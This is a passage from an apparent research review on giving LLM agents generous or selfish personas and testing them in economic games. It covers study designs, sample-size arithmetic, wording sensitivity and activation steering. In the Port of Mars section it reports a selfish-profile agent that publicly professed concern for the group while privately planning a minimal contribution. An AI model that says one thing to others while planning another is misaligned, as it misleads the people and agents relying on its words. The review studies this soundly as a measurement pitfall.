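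Han and colleagues found the same pattern for two other traits. They gave 12 models profiles such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate", using three formats from earlier research and three sets of adjectives for each. The models rated their own personalities, then judged moral dilemmas before and after a user disagreed with them. Models given a second set of profiles, which described a disciplined character, played the card game that measures risk-taking.

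Han and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict from each agent's answers whether it had the special profile or an ordinary one. The coefficients give the change in log odds for each standard deviation of the predictor. The headline coefficient for self-rated agreeableness was 3.95, so each additional standard deviation multiplied the odds that an agent had the agreeable profile by about 52 (e^3.95). The coefficient for giving in to the user was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03. It reached 0.32, a factor of about 1.4, in the most favourable of the three formats. Risk-taking did not predict the disciplined profile in any format.

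These results show that an agent can pass the check without acting differently, but they are weaker evidence that profiles generally don't affect behaviour. Han and colleagues chose the two tasks because self-ratings had related to them in the most counterintuitive ways in their earlier experiment, so a profile was less likely to work on them. It is also not obvious that a compassionate character should change its verdict on a moral dilemma because a user disagrees.

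Pooling the models may also have masked effects in opposite directions. In the earlier experiment, models that rated themselves as more agreeable gave in to the user less if they were small and more if they were large. If the profiles worked the same way, their effects on the two groups would partly cancel out.

An agent's self-ratings are easy to change. If its prompt contains the word "agreeable", it can repeat that word on a questionnaire without behaving any differently. A check is therefore more informative when the profile describes only behavior. The check should also cover traits the researcher did not mean to change. The disciplined profile in Han and colleagues' experiment raised self-rated conscientiousness even more than self-regulation, and it lowered agreeableness and openness. A generous profile might similarly make an agent more trusting, and in a trust game a trusting agent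 sends more money because it expects more back.

### Graded levels of the trait

Comparing only a generous and a selfish profile can show that the two differ, but not whether a more generous profile leads to more sharing. Several levels, such as "slightly generous", "generous" and "extremely generous", give a stronger test, since a steady rise in sharing across levels is unlikely to come from an agent's reaction to one odd word.

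Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, ran the largest test of this kind on a related trait, the Dark Factor of Personality, which is a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. They wrote descriptions of five levels of the trait and gave them to 17 open models with up to 20 billion parameters. The agents played the proposer in an ultimatum game over 40 euros and could offer either 20 euros or 8.

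At the lowest level, 91.2% of the agents offered the even split. The share fell to 77.3% at the second level, 42.2% at the third and 16.8% at the fifth. Among people who had filled in a questionnaire on the same trait, it fell from 90.0% in the lowest group to 34.4% in the highest. All 17 models moved in the expected direction.

The averages are smoother than the behaviour of individual models. The models with the strongest response always offered the even split at low levels and never at high ones, and by the third level 14 of the 17 models had stopped offering it most of the time. A gradual decline in the group average can therefore come partly from models switching at different levels. To tune one agent's generosity, a researcher needs that agent's own curve, because the average would suggest a fine control that many of the models lack.

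The wording of the profiles also overlapped with the choice being tested. The lowest level included the sentence "You prioritize fairness and cooperation over personal gain", and one of the two options was a fair split. Some of the even splits may also have been attempts to avoid rejection, because the recipient could reject the offer.

Raising the level of an assigned trait does not always change choices steadily. Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, set traits on a scale from 1 to 9 by attaching words such as "extremely", "very" and "a bit" to lists of adjectives. Seven models then decided whether to accept offers in an ultimatum game over 10 dollars, 50 times for each combination of offer and trait level. More agreeable agents accepted more often overall, but in every model except GPT-4, acceptance fell at some points as agreeableness rose. In GPT-4o-mini,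 the trend did not hold between levels 5 and 7. More open agents accepted less often, although more open people accept more often.

These results show that testing only the two ends of a scale can miss irregularities in between. They concern accepting low offers, so they do not show how a generous profile would change giving. Still, an agent set to "a bit generous" may share less than a neutral one, and only a test at that level would reveal it.

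### Counting wordings instead of answers

The usual formula for the number of independent answers needed in each arm, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference D at the 5% significance level, is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / D)²

For the 2.7 points of added generosity and an assumed standard deviation of 10, this is 15.7 × 13.7, the earlier figure of about 215. If the standard deviation were 5, the figure would be 54, and if it were 20, about 860.

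Zhang and colleagues calculated each gift from the model's token probabilities, so running their generous prompt 215 times would return 49.1% every time, not 215 independent results. Sampled answers would vary, but they would still test only one description of a generous decision maker.

For that reason, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight variants. They changed the sum to 20, 70 or 128 dollars, replaced "generous" with "prosocial" or "selfish" with "egoistic", and reworded the task as allocating money or as payments received. The generous or prosocial version produced larger gifts in all eight, as in the original pair. If the direction were random, all nine comparisons would agree about once in 256 tries. The variants share most of their text, so they are not fully independent either, but the contrast between generous and selfish prompts clearly does not depend on one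 phrase. However, the variants had no neutral version, so the 2.7-point figure still comes from a single wording.

The remedy is to write many versions of the task and profile, run all five arms on each version, and treat the difference between arms within a version as one observation. Suppose eight versions produce these differences in points between the generous arm and the irrelevant-trait arm (invented numbers): 3, 5, −1, 4, 2, 6, 0 and 5. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 2.5, so the standard error is 2.5/√8, or 0.89. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 5.1.

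If the researcher had instead asked each version 100 times and pooled the 800 answers in each arm, a standard deviation of 10 would give a standard error of 10 × √(2/800) = 0.5 and an interval from 2.0 to 4.0. This second interval is narrower, but it applies only to those eight versions.

The same method gives the number of versions to write. If the difference between arms has a standard deviation of 5 points across versions, detecting an average difference of 2.7 points takes about 29 versions. With five arms and ten answers per version in each arm, that makes 1,450 answers. Collecting them costs very little, and most of the work is writing 29 versions that really differ.

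Ferraz and colleagues used individual answers as the unit of analysis. Across the five levels, 49.1% of proposers offered the even split, with a confidence interval of 48.9% to 49.3%, based on 169,981 answers. But the rates for the 17 individual models ranged from 2.1% to 93.8%, so the interval can't be used to predict what another model would do. Phelps and Russell collected 32,400 observations from 450 simulated participants, or 72 each, and analysed them with mixed models, a type of regression that treats repeated observations from one participant as related. Researchers can use the same method to treat answers to one wording as related.

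### Profiles of ordinary people

Some researchers want agents that differ from one another as people do, so they write profiles describing whole people and test whether the agents' choices vary accordingly. These experiments bear on generosity only indirectly, but they show how much a profile that names no trait affects an agent's giving.

Cook and colleagues collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models playing their 60 fictional Americans. Which person the model was playing accounted for about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers. Gemma 3 offered less when playing someone who had studied business, education or a technical subject. For the other six models, the person accounted for between 0.1% and 5% of the variation, after an adjustment for the number of people.

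The profile affected the explanations more than the offers. When Mistral Small 3.1 played Kathleen, an accountant with a graduate degree, it offered 45% and justified this as a practical balance that fitted its professional values. Cook and colleagues conclude that most models keep their preference for near-equal offers and explain it in the character's voice.

The low percentages show that demographic detail is a poor way to create a range of generosity in most of these models. They should not count as evidence that a generous profile would fail, because nothing in these descriptions gives a model a strong reason to make a secretary more generous than an accountant. The percentages also measure only differences between profiles, so they would miss any change that all 60 profiles produced equally.

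In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) used more relevant profiles. These came from a survey with real payments in which 1,000 Americans made choices that measured 21 tendencies, including altruism, trust, reciprocity and dislike of having more than others. Each of 1,000 agents received one person's scores, along with age, gender and a few other details. The agents played an ultimatum game over 100 coins, and the researchers compared their choices with those of people in a separate experiment.

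The comparison used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the agents' answers would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. The better of two profile versions for each model reduced the distance between the proposers' offers and the human ones by 14% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18% for GPT-4o and 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the responders' decisions, the reduction was 58% to 69%. Without profiles, the models accepted almost any offer above 20 coins. They rejected low offers more often when given profiles.

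Altruistic profiles improved agreement with the human distribution, but that does not mean they produced generous agents. Without profiles, Gemini offered 40 coins almost every time. With them, its offers clustered sharply around 50, even though the agents' altruism scores differed. The profiles raised offers across the group but did little to make the agents differ from one another. Kitadai and colleagues also had no neutral arm, so some of the improvement may come from having any profile at all.

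Their design cannot show whether an agent behaves like the particular person in its profile because, as they acknowledge, the survey and the game had different participants. In the same data, every agent has an altruism score and an offer, so a researcher could test generosity more directly by checking whether agents with higher scores offer more.

### Why some effects are large and others are absent

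Part of the difference comes from which trait the profile assigns. "Selfish" describes how someone divides money, and honesty-humility covers greed and fairness, so both are relevant to a dictator game. A degree in accounting is only loosely relevant, and emotionality hardly at all. When researchers report that "persona prompting" works or doesn't work, they are often comparing a trait that implies a choice with a description that doesn't.

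A trait can be relevant to a task without determining the choice. In the experiment by Ferraz and colleagues, the agents also played the recipient, who could accept 8 euros out of 40 or reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. Acceptance rose from 68.9% at the lowest level of the Dark Factor to 91.6% at the third, then fell to 75.4% at the highest. The share of justifications containing the word "fairness" fell across the levels, as one would expect, from 89% to 9%.

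Ferraz and colleagues suggest that explicit payoffs left little room for personality to affect choices, and that safety training may make models resist the most selfish profiles. A simpler reading is that the profile did not favour either answer. A considerate recipient can accept so that both players get something, and a ruthless one can accept because 8 euros is better than none. When Ferraz and colleagues wrote stronger prompts explaining what each trait level meant for the payoffs, the correlation between level and acceptance went from −.29 to .46 in the five models they tested. This fits the simpler reading, but it is also leakage, because the stronger prompts supplied a link between trait and choice that the agents had not made themselves.

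Other null results occurred because the models' choices had little room to change. Five of the 17 models accepted the 8 euros every time at every level, so no profile made a difference to them. Similarly, the word "generous" made a difference of only 2.7 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment because the model was already close to an even split.

The same profile affects different models to very different degrees. Ferraz and colleagues attributed 37% of the variation in proposers' choices to the level of the trait, 23% to the model, and 22% to differences in how each model responded to the trait. The correlation between trait level and fair offers ranged from −.04 in one model to −.87 in another. A published effect from one model is a weak guide to another, so anyone who deploys an agent with a generous profile has to test it on the model they use.

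The evidence is mixed on whether newer models respond less to an assigned disposition. Cook and colleagues describe persona effects as weaker and less reliable in newer models. Ferraz and colleagues gave their five levels to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 in a smaller test and found even sharper switches between fair and selfish choices than in the open models. Differences in the profiles may explain both findings. Cook and colleagues described people's lives and left the model to infer how they would share, whereas Ferraz and colleagues described how far each agent would go to benefit itself. A model that is better at following instructions could well follow Ferraz and colleagues' profiles more closely while its offers under Cook and colleagues' profiles stay near an even split.

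## Whether the effect holds in other games, stakes and rounds

If a generous profile raises an agent's gifts in the dictator game, the agent may have inferred a disposition from the profile, or it may only associate the word "generous" with larger numbers when asked to divide money. Both explanations predict larger gifts, so telling them apart requires other games. An agent that inferred a generous disposition should also return more in a trust game and put more into a common fund, even though its profile mentions neither. It should play as usual when its choice affects nobody else.

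Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, tested one-line profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5" in ten game roles. With GPT-4.1, the altruism level substantially changed how much dictators gave, how much second players returned in a trust game, and how much players put into a common fund. It had little effect in a game about risking one's own money or a game about guessing a number close to other people's guesses. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, showed much the same pattern across traits and games.

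The altruism level also had little effect in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, and that result is harder to justify. Each firm's output lowers the price the other receives, so an altruistic firm should produce less, unless it cares more about its customers. The model may apply altruism when a task looks like giving but not when its choices harm the other player by lowering a price.

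Jackson and colleagues then used the profiles to predict people's behavior. For each person, they found the profile that best matched the person's choices in several games, and had the model play another game with that profile. The predictions had 1.11 times the error of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in that game. Using a randomly drawn human choice as the prediction gave 1.43 times that model's error. The 1.11 figure somewhat overstates the profiles' accuracy, because it uses whichever number of traits worked best for each game. The result is also better evidence for profiles in general than for generosity, since the three traits that best reproduced human play overall were risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust.

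### Social Value Orientation in the centipede game

Saponara and colleagues tested Social Value Orientation (SVO) profiles in two versions of the centipede game, a game the profiles never mention. If neither player takes in six turns, both get nothing in the zero-end version and half the pot each in the fair-end version. The researchers had SVO scores and game data from 164 people who played the zero-end version and 162 who played the fair-end version.

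The experiment covered eight models with reasoning switched off: GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4, two sizes of Qwen3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B. Without a profile, most models were far more predictable than people. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smaller Qwen model and Gemma took the money almost every time at most turns, while GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the money from the third turn on.

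Saponara and colleagues then gave each model the 56 SVO profiles that occurred among the human players, and weighted the results by how common each profile was. They measured the average gap between the model's probability of taking and the human players' probability. If people take 40% of the time at a turn and the model takes 90%, the gap at that turn is 0.5. With profiles, the average gap fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game. The mean reduction per model was 25% in the zero-end game and 36% in the fair-end game.

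Even so, six of the eight models in the zero-end game and three in the fair-end game stayed further from human play than an agent that flips a coin at every turn. Some of the improvement probably comes from averaging, because a model that always takes becomes one that takes most of the time across 56 profiles, which is closer to people's mixed choices. The direction in which the profiles moved each choice is therefore stronger evidence that they worked than the fit to human play.

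To measure that direction, Saponara and colleagues fitted a curve for each turn to the choices of all eight models:

P(take) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × SVO)))

A negative β₁ means that a higher SVO makes taking less likely. The table shows the estimated probabilities of taking at 8 degrees, the selfish chooser's score, and at 37 degrees, the equal chooser's score.

| Turn | Zero-end, SVO 8 | Zero-end, SVO 37 | Fair-end, SVO 8 | Fair-end, SVO 37 |
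|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| Third | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Sixth (last) | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

A higher SVO lowered the chance of taking at eleven of the twelve turns. The exception was the last turn of the zero-end game, where taking gives the chooser 180 and the partner 60, and passing leaves both with nothing. Taking is better for both players there, and a more prosocial profile made the models slightly more likely to take. If the models had merely associated prosocial profiles with passing, they would have become less likely to take, so this exception is some of the best evidence in the study that they connected the profile with its consequences for both players.

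The last turn of the fair-end game is effectively a dictator game, because no later move can reward or punish the choice. The chooser can take 180 and leave 60, or pass and give both players 140. Passing lowers the chooser's payoff by 40 and raises the partner's by 80, so it is better for anyone who weighs the partner's payoff at more than half their own, which corresponds to an SVO above about 27 degrees. A player at 8 degrees should therefore always take and one at 37 degrees should always pass, but models given those profiles took 54% and 33% of the time. The difference is in the right direction but much smaller than the profiles imply, partly because the curve pools models that respond to profiles with models that hardly do.

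A model could play like people without understanding the game. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to human play in the fair-end version, yet it was one of three models with less than a 23% chance of passing the comprehension test the human players took. It almost always failed a question about what one player receives when the other takes on the third turn.

Each profile also told the model to act on the stated preferences in other tasks. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can work out what a disposition implies in an unfamiliar game when told to apply it, but not whether the disposition would carry over without that instruction.

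The models' own SVO scores were much less useful. Saponara and colleagues gave each model the slider task without a profile, in four versions. The model either chose as a participant or predicted a participant's choice, and the nine options appeared in the usual order or reversed. On average, scores were higher when the model predicted someone else's choice and lower when the options were reversed. With the options in the usual order, GPT-5.4 had a selfish score when choosing and a prosocial one when predicting. Across the models, the researchers found no link between these scores and default play in the centipede games. They conclude that SVO profiles are useful because models can turn a described preference into matching choices, which doesn't require them to have stable preferences of their own.

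### Small stakes and reversed personas

The evidence that a profile keeps its direction is much weaker in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, models played ten rounds against copies of themselves. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation with two options, A and B, and tells each agent to keep its total penalty low. If both choose B, the cooperative option, each gets a penalty of 2. If both choose A, each gets 6. If they differ, the player who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10.

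The researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. This changes the units but not which option is better, so in theory it should not affect the agents' choices. One line of the prompt told each agent either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." The main experiment included 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions across five models and five languages.

Some models' cooperation depended heavily on the size of the penalties. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time at the smallest penalties and 91% when they were double their original size, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37% and 45%. Most of the large changes occurred when the penalties were at or below their original size. This may be why GPT-4o, in the experiment mentioned earlier, hardly reacted when the value of each point rose from $50 to $5,000.

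The next table shows how many percentage points more often each model cooperated as a cooperative character than as a selfish one. A negative number means the selfish character cooperated more. The researchers reported the last model separately because its provider had marked it as a preview.

| Model | All penalties 1 or less | Some penalties above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
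| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +58 | +68 |

At the smallest stakes, all five main models cooperated more when the prompt told them to be selfish than when it told them to be cooperative. Once the penalties were larger, Claude and Gemini 3.5 followed the instruction, while GPT-5.4 Nano stopped responding to it. Qwen and Grok did the opposite of the instruction at every size of penalty. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated 7% of the time as a cooperative character and 80% as a selfish one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was not one of the five main models, never did the opposite of its instruction.

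Qwen's result is too large and too consistent to be noise. The researchers think the most likely cause is the game's crime story. A suspect can cooperate with either a partner in crime or the interrogator, and a model that interprets "cooperative" as helpful to the interrogator would choose option A. If so, Qwen was following its profile but interpreting it differently from the researchers.

That doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini 3.5 changed direction with the stakes. The paper offers four possible causes, which could all be at work:

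- The story and the persona line stay the same while the numbers shrink, so they may count for more when the penalties are tiny.
- Models may process small decimals differently, because they rarely see rewards written that way and split them into different tokens.
- Companies train their models differently after the initial training on text.
- Models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes.

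The first cause and the ambiguous story would together explain most of the table. If tiny penalties make a model rely more on the story, and the story suggests cooperating with the interrogator, then a cooperative character would choose A at small stakes and B at larger ones. Nobody has tested this combination. The researchers propose removing the story while keeping the numbers, which would be a good test. They did find that, with Gemini 3.5, writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about one point, compared with about ten points for a tenfold change in the penalties. The number of decimals is therefore unlikely to be the cause, though more unusual formats might matter.

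The comparison between languages is less reliable, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. The table pools all five languages, so those two prompts may have caused some of the odd behaviour.

### Longer games with several players

In the one-shot dictator game, a generous profile and a selfish one favor opposite choices. In a game with many rounds, they can favor the same choice, because a selfish player may help a partner to get help later.

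In Port of Mars, five settlers divide their time between shared infrastructure and their own points. The game lasts nine rounds, though the agents don't know that. Slumbers and colleagues put five agents with different SVO angles in each group, explained the measure in the prompt and told each agent its angle. The agent at −15 degrees spent 3 time-blocks per round on the infrastructure, and the agent at 60 degrees spent 7. The agent at −15 degrees also played 60% of the cards that earn points by damaging the infrastructure, while the agent at 60 degrees played 20%. The agent at −15 degrees finished with about 10 points and the agent at 60 degrees with 4.

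The rise in spending is good evidence that an SVO profile works outside simple allocation games, at least for Gemini 1.5 Flash, the only model in the study. Use of damaging cards did not fall steadily as the angle rose. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that a prosocial player can make up for a damaging card by spending more on repairs.

The agents also differed more by profile than human groups with similar outlooks did. In another experiment, Slumbers and colleagues wrote profiles for four cultural outlooks from the original study of people playing Port of Mars. Agents with the two individualist profiles spent 13 and 17 time-blocks in total on the infrastructure, and agents with the two communitarian profiles spent 32 and 34. In the original study, the human groups all spent around 50, with no significant difference between them. Part of the gap between the agents is leakage, since one communitarian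 profile told the agent to prioritise the welfare of the community.

Agents in this game also talk, and a selfish agent can sound generous. When the agent with a social value orientation (SVO) of −15 degrees led the group, it told the others that "the Port's health comes first" and then planned to contribute "a minimal amount". A researcher who scored only the conversation would have ranked some selfish agents among the most public-spirited. Groups survived less often when their leader had a high SVO.

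A prosocial profile can also benefit the agents themselves. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, had three Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents bargain over resources for ten rounds, with no obligation to keep their promises. Agents with selfish profiles fell short of their promises more often than prosocial agents did, and ended with resources worth 300 on average, compared with 343 for prosocial agents. In such a game, a selfish agent has a reason to behave like a generous one, so a high rate of kept promises is weak evidence of which profile an agent has.

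### One round or six in the trust game

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, compared the same roles in short and long versions of a trust game. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they asked ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot, now called Gemini) to play as a selfish player, as an unselfish player or with no role. The sender had 12 points and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12, and the points sent were tripled. One version lasted one round and another lasted six. A third lasted up to six rounds but ended early if a die rolled after a round came up six.

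The selfish Claude sent 20% of its points in the single-round game, 66% in the first round of the six-round game and 18% in the first round of the game with the die. The jump to 66% could be good strategy, since a selfish sender with five more rounds might share more early to build a profitable relationship. But the game with the die lasts four rounds on average, which is long enough for the same strategy, so the drop to 18% seems more like instability than strategy. ChatGPT-4 was steadier, sending 23% in the single-round game and 35% in the six-round game when selfish, and about 75% in both when unselfish.

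The amount returned is a cleaner measure of generosity, because a receiver in a single-round game has nothing to gain by repaying. In that game, the three models returned between 0% and 17% as selfish receivers and between 37% and 50% as unselfish ones. Each model also returned more as an unselfish receiver in the six-round game. The profile's effect therefore had the same direction in both game lengths, though its size sometimes changed a lot.

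People were less consistent from one game to another. Ou and colleagues split their human comparison group, 82 women from an earlier experiment, by how much they gave in a dictator game. Those who gave least returned 18% in the single-round trust game, and those who gave most returned 20%. The words "selfish" and "unselfish" produced much larger differences in the models' behavior than the gap between these two groups. Strong consistency between games may therefore be a sign that an agent is playing a simplified character.

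These models are old. The researchers tested them on the public chat pages and ran many games in a row in each conversation. A model could copy its earlier answers, so the hundreds of games per condition count as fewer independent observations.

### Personas in Split or Steal

A persona can also have little effect for reasons unrelated to whether the agent adopted it. For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 short biographies of Portuguese characters, including Francisco, who gives more than he receives, and Pedro, a car salesman who always thinks of his own financial gain. Four open models played these characters for 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no character. The two players talked before each choice. If both split, they get 3 points each. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.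 If both steal, they get 1 each.

Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Characters the researchers had classed as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently, while the self-interested and analytical ones stole more often from a partner who split. But the differences were limited, because Phi 4 and Ministral 3 split in every round of most sessions, whichever character they played.

A generous persona can't increase sharing in a model that already cooperates by default. The rules also give a selfish persona a reason to split. Two players who split for all 15 rounds earn 45 points each, while a player who steals in the first round and then faces a partner who steals for the rest of the game earns 5 + 14 = 19. A selfish but sensible Pedro could therefore split as often as the generous Francisco, and a researcher would learn little from seeing them behave alike. A single-round game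 would separate them better, because a player who cares only about points should always steal.

The comparison between characters is also weak, because the 160 sessions include only one for each combination of character, model and temperature, and the analytical group has only two characters. Leon and colleagues warn that the models' defaults limit how well the effect of the persona can be isolated.

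### Rewording an identical problem

The games above differ in their incentives, so a change in behaviour between them may be reasonable, but a change between two descriptions of the same game is harder to justify. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* gives a way to measure such changes by dividing a task into x, the features that affect payoffs, such as the sum and the multiplier, and z, everything else about its presentation. An agent's behaviour is portable if its choices depend only on x.

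The test has four steps:

1. Write many versions of one game that differ only in z, and collect the agent's choices in each for many values of x.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts choices from x, using some of the versions.
3. Fit the same regression on a version left out of the first fit.
4. Use both regressions to predict new choices in the left-out version, and compare the results.

The comparison uses the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here P is the distribution of pairs of prediction and actual choice under the first regression, and Q is the distribution under the second:

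TV(P, Q) = max |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|, over all functions f with values between 0 and 1

For any way of scoring the pairs from 0 to 1, the average scores under the two regressions differ by at most TV. A TV of 0 means that what the researcher learned from the other wordings works equally well for the new one.

The researchers sorted predictions into bins before computing the distance. They compared both regressions with the same actual choices, so the distance can't exceed the share of choices for which the two predictions fall into different bins. If the bins differ for 40 choices out of 100, the distance is at most 0.40.

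Four models, including GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 70B, played seven games with 40 wordings each. The average distance between results from different wordings was 0.05 for choices between lotteries and about 0.20 for number-guessing and for games shown as a payoff matrix. It was 0.46 for the public goods game, 0.48 for the ultimatum game, and 0.53 for both the dictator and the trust game. Results from one wording were therefore least informative about another in the games that researchers use to study generosity. Asking models to reason step by step reduced the average distance from 0.37 to 0.33, but raised it slightly in the dictator game and considerably in the ultimatum game.

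The distance of 0.53 may overstate the effect of wording, because two predictions that differ by a few dollars count as completely different if they fall on either side of a bin's edge. The researchers also measured how much the wording helped to explain choices after accounting for the payoffs. Averaged over the games, it added only 7.6 percentage points of explained variance without step-by-step reasoning and 3.4 with it. Some sensitivity to wording may also be reasonable, since a new story can change who the recipient seems to be, and a generous person need not treat every recipient alike.

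The agents in this study had no assigned traits, so the figures describe their default behaviour. The method is easy to extend to agents with assigned profiles. A researcher can add the profile's level of generosity to x, fit the regression on some wordings, and check whether it predicts the profile's effect in the others.

### Testing a profile across games

The researcher should write down the predictions before collecting any answers, including tasks where the profile should make no difference. Otherwise almost any pattern can pass for generosity after the fact. For a generous profile compared with one that describes an irrelevant trait, the list might look like this:

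| Task | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Dictator game in which each unit given is worth four to the recipient | Gives more |
| Trust game with one round, as the second player | Returns more |
| Last turn of the fair-end centipede game | Passes more often |
| Last turn of the zero-end centipede game | No change, since taking is better for both |
| Lottery that affects only the agent | No change |

Each task then needs several stakes, including some below 1, and at least ten wordings. With three stakes, ten wordings, the five profiles from the previous section and ten answers for each combination, the five tasks require 7,500 answers. Cost is rarely an obstacle, since collecting 40,000 decisions from each model in the payoff-scaling experiment cost between about $4 and $67.

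The number of rounds needs its own comparison. The researcher can run the trust game for one round and for six, tell the agent how many rounds there will be, and analyse the first round separately. In that round the partner has not yet acted, so the agent can respond only to its profile and expectations. In later rounds, its choices also reflect its reactions to the partner.

The results should list sign reversals separately from weak effects. An effect is weak or absent if its confidence interval includes zero or lies just above it, and the usual remedies are to collect more answers or use a task that leaves more room for the effect to appear. An effect is reversed if its whole interval lies below zero. More answers will only confirm a reversal, so the researcher has to find out how the agent understood the profile, for instance by asking it which option a generous player would choose and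 why.

Averages hide this difference. In the payoff-scaling experiment, Claude's persona effect was −22 points at two of the ten scales and averaged +21 at the other eight, so the overall average of +12 looks like a modest success. The five main models averaged about −11 points at the larger stakes, although two followed the instruction, two did the opposite and one ignored it.

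## Changing generosity inside the model

A profile can affect an agent's choices only by changing the numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt. Researchers who have a copy of the model can change those numbers directly, without changing the prompt. If the agent then gives more, it can't be following an instruction to be generous, because the prompt contains none.

### Activations and steering vectors

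*Steering Prosocial AI Agents* (Ma, 2025) explains how this works in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The model turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, and each layer adds something to each number. The numbers at a given layer are called its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. Because each layer mostly adds to what the earlier ones produced, a change at one layer usually carries through to the answer.

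A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for a combination that distinguishes generous from selfish behaviour. They run the model many times under generous prompts and many times under selfish ones, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

x = mean(generous runs) − mean(selfish runs)

The result is a steering vector. To use it, they add a multiple of it to the activations at the same layer while the model answers some other prompt:

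a' = a + βx

A positive β pushes the model towards the generous runs and a negative β towards the selfish ones. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) in the generous runs and (1, 2) in the selfish runs. Then x = (2, −1). If a neutral prompt produces (2, 2), steering with β = 0.5 changes the activations to (3, 1.5), and β = −0.5 changes them to (1, 2.5).

The vector picks up every difference between the two sets of runs, including differences in tone. To correct for this, Ma built a second vector from a dictator game over 20 dollars, using the difference between runs in which the model gave 10 dollars and runs in which it gave nothing. Ma then kept only the part of the first vector that lies along the second. If the second vector were (1, 0) in the example, Ma would inject (2, 0) and drop the −1, which might affect only how the answer sounds.

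This makes the intervention more precise. But a vector that lies along the difference between answering "10" and answering "0" comes close to setting the answer directly, so it is weaker evidence of a general disposition than a vector that works in tasks with different answers.

### Features and patching

Another way to untangle the activations is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, is a fixed direction whose strength varies from prompt to prompt. Features often have a recognisable meaning. In the dictionary Zhang and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B, one feature at layer 23 mainly makes tokens such as "split" and "50" more likely, and one at layer 28 does the same for "zero" and "0". The dictionary has 64 features for every activation, which makes 262,144 per layer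 and about 8.4 million in total.

A feature that is stronger under a generous prompt may not affect the gift, and activation patching tests whether it does. The researcher runs the model under a generous prompt and a selfish one, records the features, then reruns one prompt with selected features set to their values from the other run. For example, if a feature has a strength of 4 under the generous prompt and 1 under the selfish one, the researcher sets it to 1 while the model answers the generous prompt. The researcher changes nothing else, so any change in the gift comes from the overwritten features.

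### Which features change the gift

Zhang and colleagues started from the pair of prompts that differ only in the words "generous" and "selfish", and from the eight variants of that pair. For each feature, they measured how far the difference in activations between the two prompts points along the feature's direction:

score = (activations under generous − activations under selfish) · feature direction

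They kept features that scored among the highest in their layer for all nine pairs, always with the same sign, and took the 2,048 with the largest average scores. These make up 0.024% of the dictionary and lie mostly in the middle layers.

Zhang and colleagues next ranked the 2,048 features by the tasks that activate them. One set of 90 questions covered stereotypes, sentiment and common misconceptions, and another 90 required reasoning in several steps. A feature that is active on 10 questions from the first set and 30 from the second scores (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5. They labelled the top 328 features "System 2" and the bottom 327 "System 1", after the psychologists' distinction between deliberate and intuitive thinking, but they don't claim that the model has two such systems.

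Patching the System 2 features from the selfish run into the generous run lowered the average gift by 10.3 points. Patching the System 1 features lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching an equally large random sample of unclassified features lowered it by 0.6. Patching in the opposite direction raised gifts under the selfish prompt. The two prompts produce gifts 27 points apart, so 328 features out of 8.4 million account for more than a third of the difference.

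The random sample is a strict control because it came from the same 2,048 candidates. Its features also distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one in all nine pairs, yet they hardly affected the gift. Part of a model's internal activity can therefore reflect the word "generous" without changing what the model gives, much as an agent can pass a manipulation check and then share no more than before.

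It is less clear that the effective features represent generosity. Zhang and colleagues also grouped features by the tokens they promote, and found that features linked to strategy words changed gifts substantially, while those linked to words for feelings had little effect. The strategy words include "split", "equal" and "minimal", but also "0", "40", "50" and "60", which are possible answers in the dictator game. Some of the 10.3 points may therefore come from features that favour one number over another. They left the first and last layers out of their interventions, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

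### One vector in several games

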